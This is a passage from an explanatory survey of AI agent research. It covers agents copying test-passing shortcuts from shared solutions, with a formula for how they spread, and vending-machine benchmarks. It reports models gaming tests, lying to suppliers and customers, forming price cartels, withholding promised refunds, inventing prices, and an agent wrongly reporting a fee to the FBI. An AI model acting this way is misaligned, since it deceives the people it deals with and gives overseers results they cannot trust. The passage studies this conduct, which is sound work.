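| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

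Six other open models stayed below 1% on the first attempt. A low rate may mean that a model rejected the shortcut, or that it couldn't recognise or reproduce it. The Qwen source's trick looked like ordinary test set-up, which may explain why other models copied it more often than the Gemma source's trick.

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the shortcut at first, but did so in about a quarter of the cases where its own attempt had failed. Failure seems to make some models more willing to copy. However, the columns cover different cases, because a model that uses a working shortcut immediately passes and is not counted in the last column. This helps explain Claude Opus 4.7's lower figure there.

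Hu and colleagues also passed programs along a chain in which each agent saw only the previous agent's work. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the shortcuts. On hard tasks, shortcuts persisted in several chains after the original source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one shortcut became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

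A simple formula describes when a rare shortcut spreads:

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the probability that it adopts the shortcut if one example contains it, and u is its success rate without such examples. If a small share x of the passing programs contain the shortcut, a fraction of about kx of the agents see it and kxθ adopt it. Dividing kxθ by u gives the shortcut's share of the next set of passing programs, which is R times x. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents succeed honestly 80% of the time, so the shortcut dies out. If they succeed honestly only 30% of the time, R is 1.67 and the shortcut spreads.

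Shortcuts also spread through a shared memory of past solutions and test results, which is closer to Anthropic's forum. Asking agents to review their own code or adding a separate reviewer reduced the problem, but reviewers also rejected some correct programs. Hu and colleagues deliberately started with agents trained to cheat, so their results show that a shortcut can spread once an agent has it, but not how often this happens in a research team like Anthropic's.

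### What a comparison without sharing would have to show

Sharing findings could make agents converge faster on any idea that scores well, whether or not it serves the true objective. Neither Anthropic study establishes this. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings, and agents did best when they could search a local copy of everything, but the study had no comparison team that didn't share. Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one run, and the proportion of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Another run, which had the forum and a literature survey but no internet access, reached 29.4%. Since removing internet access is unlikely to help that much, differences of this size may be noise.

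Two other studies suggest that sharing helps agents build on good ideas. *Learning to Share* (2026) reports that parallel agents with a selective shared memory succeeded more often than agents without one and finished tasks 8.4 minutes sooner on average. In *AutoScientists* (2026), isolated agents found improvements that were incompatible with one another, and their best result levelled off below that of the full system.

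But agents can converge without sharing anything. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) found that independent agents drifted towards a narrow set of topics, and almost half of their findings overlapped substantially. Agents that shared their work explored more widely. The agents in this study were looking for many different discoveries, so knowing what others had found gave them a reason to look elsewhere, whereas agents working towards a single score have more reason to copy the leader.

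Sharing doesn't guarantee coordination either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes but implemented the same two features within 13 minutes of each other. For the second feature, one agent had posted a note claiming the work, but the note could help only if the other agent read it in time.

A clean test would change only who can read the notes. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) used this design on tasks that two agents had to solve together. Pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when they shared notes, but never when their notes were private, although they had the same tools and still wrote notes. This is unsurprising because the tasks required communication, but the same method would work for research teams.

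Such a test would need several teams with shared notes and several with private ones. Half of each group would start from the same prompt and half from different directions. Researchers could measure how quickly each method spreads through a team. If private teams with the same prompt converge as fast as sharing teams, the common model and prompt are probably responsible. The test would show that sharing speeds up good and bad ideas alike only if the sharing teams converged faster both on methods that improve a withheld score and on shortcuts that raise only the visible one. Researchers would have to keep the withheld score from the agents during the test, because the agents could otherwise start working towards it too.

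## Agents left to run a shop

Anthropic's research agents worked towards one score for days. An agent that runs a shop works towards a more familiar target, money, but may have to do so over months of simulated time. Its options each day depend on what it ordered, promised and wrote down earlier, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business, to test whether language models stay coherent over a long task. They founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

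### A simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and waits a few days for the goods to reach its storage room. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, follows the first agent's instructions to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products.

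Each of these tasks is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model. One person also played for five hours through a similar text interface. These are some of the results from early 2025:

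| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average items sold | Fewest items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

In its best run, Sonnet tracked the stock and average daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The score understates this difference because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day. Even Sonnet's lowest score was better than GPT-4o's average.

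### The misread delivery

Most failures began when the agent tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to restock that morning. If the goods hadn't come yet, because they were arriving later in the day, the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait and check again, but it often treated the error as a much larger problem.

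In its shortest run, Sonnet also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It emailed executives who did not exist, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of not sending them. It then emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

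After a similar mistake, o3-mini started describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and it made no working call for about 1,300 messages. The model's own transcript may have kept it in this loop, as in Gumaan's experiments with failed calls, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

Sonnet had changed its approach after the error but had not rechecked the belief behind the change. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover after more than 800 messages. The model reread a delivery email, found that the supplier had sent it after the failed restocking attempt, and had the helper try again.

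### Was memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson argue that growing input length does not by itself explain why models lose track. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory had filled up, when its input was no longer growing. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

That correlation is weak evidence because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run. But even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that memory caused the failures, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will tend to reach both points later.

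Once its memory is full, the agent also starts to lose its oldest messages, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against growing input as the cause than against forgetting. A better test varied the size of the memory. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories than with smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting were the cause. However, the test covered only this one small model, with five runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs.

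The researchers also removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales did not rise, and the model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. A small fee may have helped keep the agent working because it made waiting cost money.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge the agent, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A second version, the Arena, places several agents' machines at the same location.

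Models now do much better. Anthropic confirms in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that the model averaged $8,017.59, compared with the previous record of $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives newer results. The table combines average balances from solo runs with the conduct that Andon Labs reported, some of it from the Arena:

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
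|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers and customers |
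| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

With only five or six runs per model, small differences mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard gives margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181 for their balances. Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is less likely to be luck.

### Exploring, recovering or keeping to a plan

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers. They seem to keep to one routine while exploring within it. The early results fit this pattern. Sonnet checked its money, recorded sales and reordered in much the same way throughout its best run, while o3-mini had periods when it only waited.

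It is unclear whether better models also recover faster. A steady rate of tool use could mean that a model recovers quickly from mistakes, or that it makes fewer serious ones. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another test of vending agents, points out that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why agents succeed or fail. Researchers could measure recovery by causing the same late delivery in every run and counting the days until sales resume.

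Memory may still matter for newer models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that, at the highest effort setting, Claude Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. The harness therefore had to compact (shorten) the model's history more than twice as often to free space. Opus 4.8 also earned less, possibly in part because compaction lost details.

### The conduct behind the balance

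Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, deceived other players, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one message, the model asked a competitor to join an arrangement to sell snacks at $2.50 and water at $3.00.

The $8,018 comes from solo runs, which have no competitors, so the collusion can't explain it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* places the cartel in the Arena. False claims to suppliers and unpaid refunds could have raised the solo balance, but Anthropic does not say by how much.

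Opus 4.6 had promised one customer a $3.50 refund but had not sent it. In its reasoning, the model decided not to pay, then objected that claiming to have paid would be dishonest. It next decided to pay because more emails would take too much time, but then leaned towards not paying. Anthropic notes that the model was right that time mattered, since every action used up simulated time. The score reflected the money and the time, but not the broken promise.

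The instructions told the agent to "do what it takes" to maximise profits and said that only its bank balance counted. Anthropic is unsure how much this wording contributed, but it advises developers to be careful about telling Opus 4.6 to focus entirely on one narrow measure.

Astra had the highest balance in the table without lying, so a model does not need to lie to do well. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, while GPT-6 Sol behaved worse than earlier GPT models and earned more than most of them. But comparing models can't show whether lying raises a model's balance, because the models also differ in skill. A fairer test would run the same model with and without the instruction to do what it takes, and compare both its balance and its conduct.

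### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also put an agent called Claudius in charge of a real shop. It opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with Claudius running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits by stocking popular products. Claudius lost money, gave discounts too freely and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" because it made too many mistakes.

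Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory now always showed what each item had cost.

According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

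Supervision by another agent helped less. Anthropic added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop even more per item than a discount. It also approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment as it denied, so a refusal would have given Claudius little reason to stop asking. Both agents ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, shared many blind spots. They sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until stricter prompts stopped this.

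Giving in to customers was the most persistent mistake. Anthropic had identified it in the first phase, and better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but employees found other ways to exploit this tendency. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and backed down when an employee objected. Each correction fixed the immediate problem but didn't make the agent more cautious in general. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful.

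Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during the second phase, although the shop still could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales, before costs, at more than $14,000 across seven machines in several companies' offices.

It is hard to say what produced the improvement, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions and opened new locations over the same period. It also noticed that employees were growing tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop, and they found new ways to get free goods. Futurism reports that the agent there went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

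Starting a business may be harder still. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents think up and run their own businesses in the real world. The 15 businesses it lists had made a total of 12 sales, and all had lost money. The business with the smallest loss, $18, had made no sales, so here too an agent could limit its losses by doing very little.

### Two ways to the same balance

Claudius and the agents in Vending-Bench 2 were all told to make a profit, but Claudius was too generous and many of the others were ruthless. Vending-Bench 2 used newer models, more strongly worded instructions and simulated customers instead of real people, and any of these might explain the difference. No experiment has changed only one of them.

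You also can't tell from an agent's balance how it earned the money. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. On a thousand cans, the lie would save $350, as much as an honest agent would save by finding a supplier that charged $1.00. Both agents would also look persistent, because each kept asking for a lower price until it got one.

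To tell them apart, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 met the second condition in another run, where it invented a former distributor's prices by multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79.
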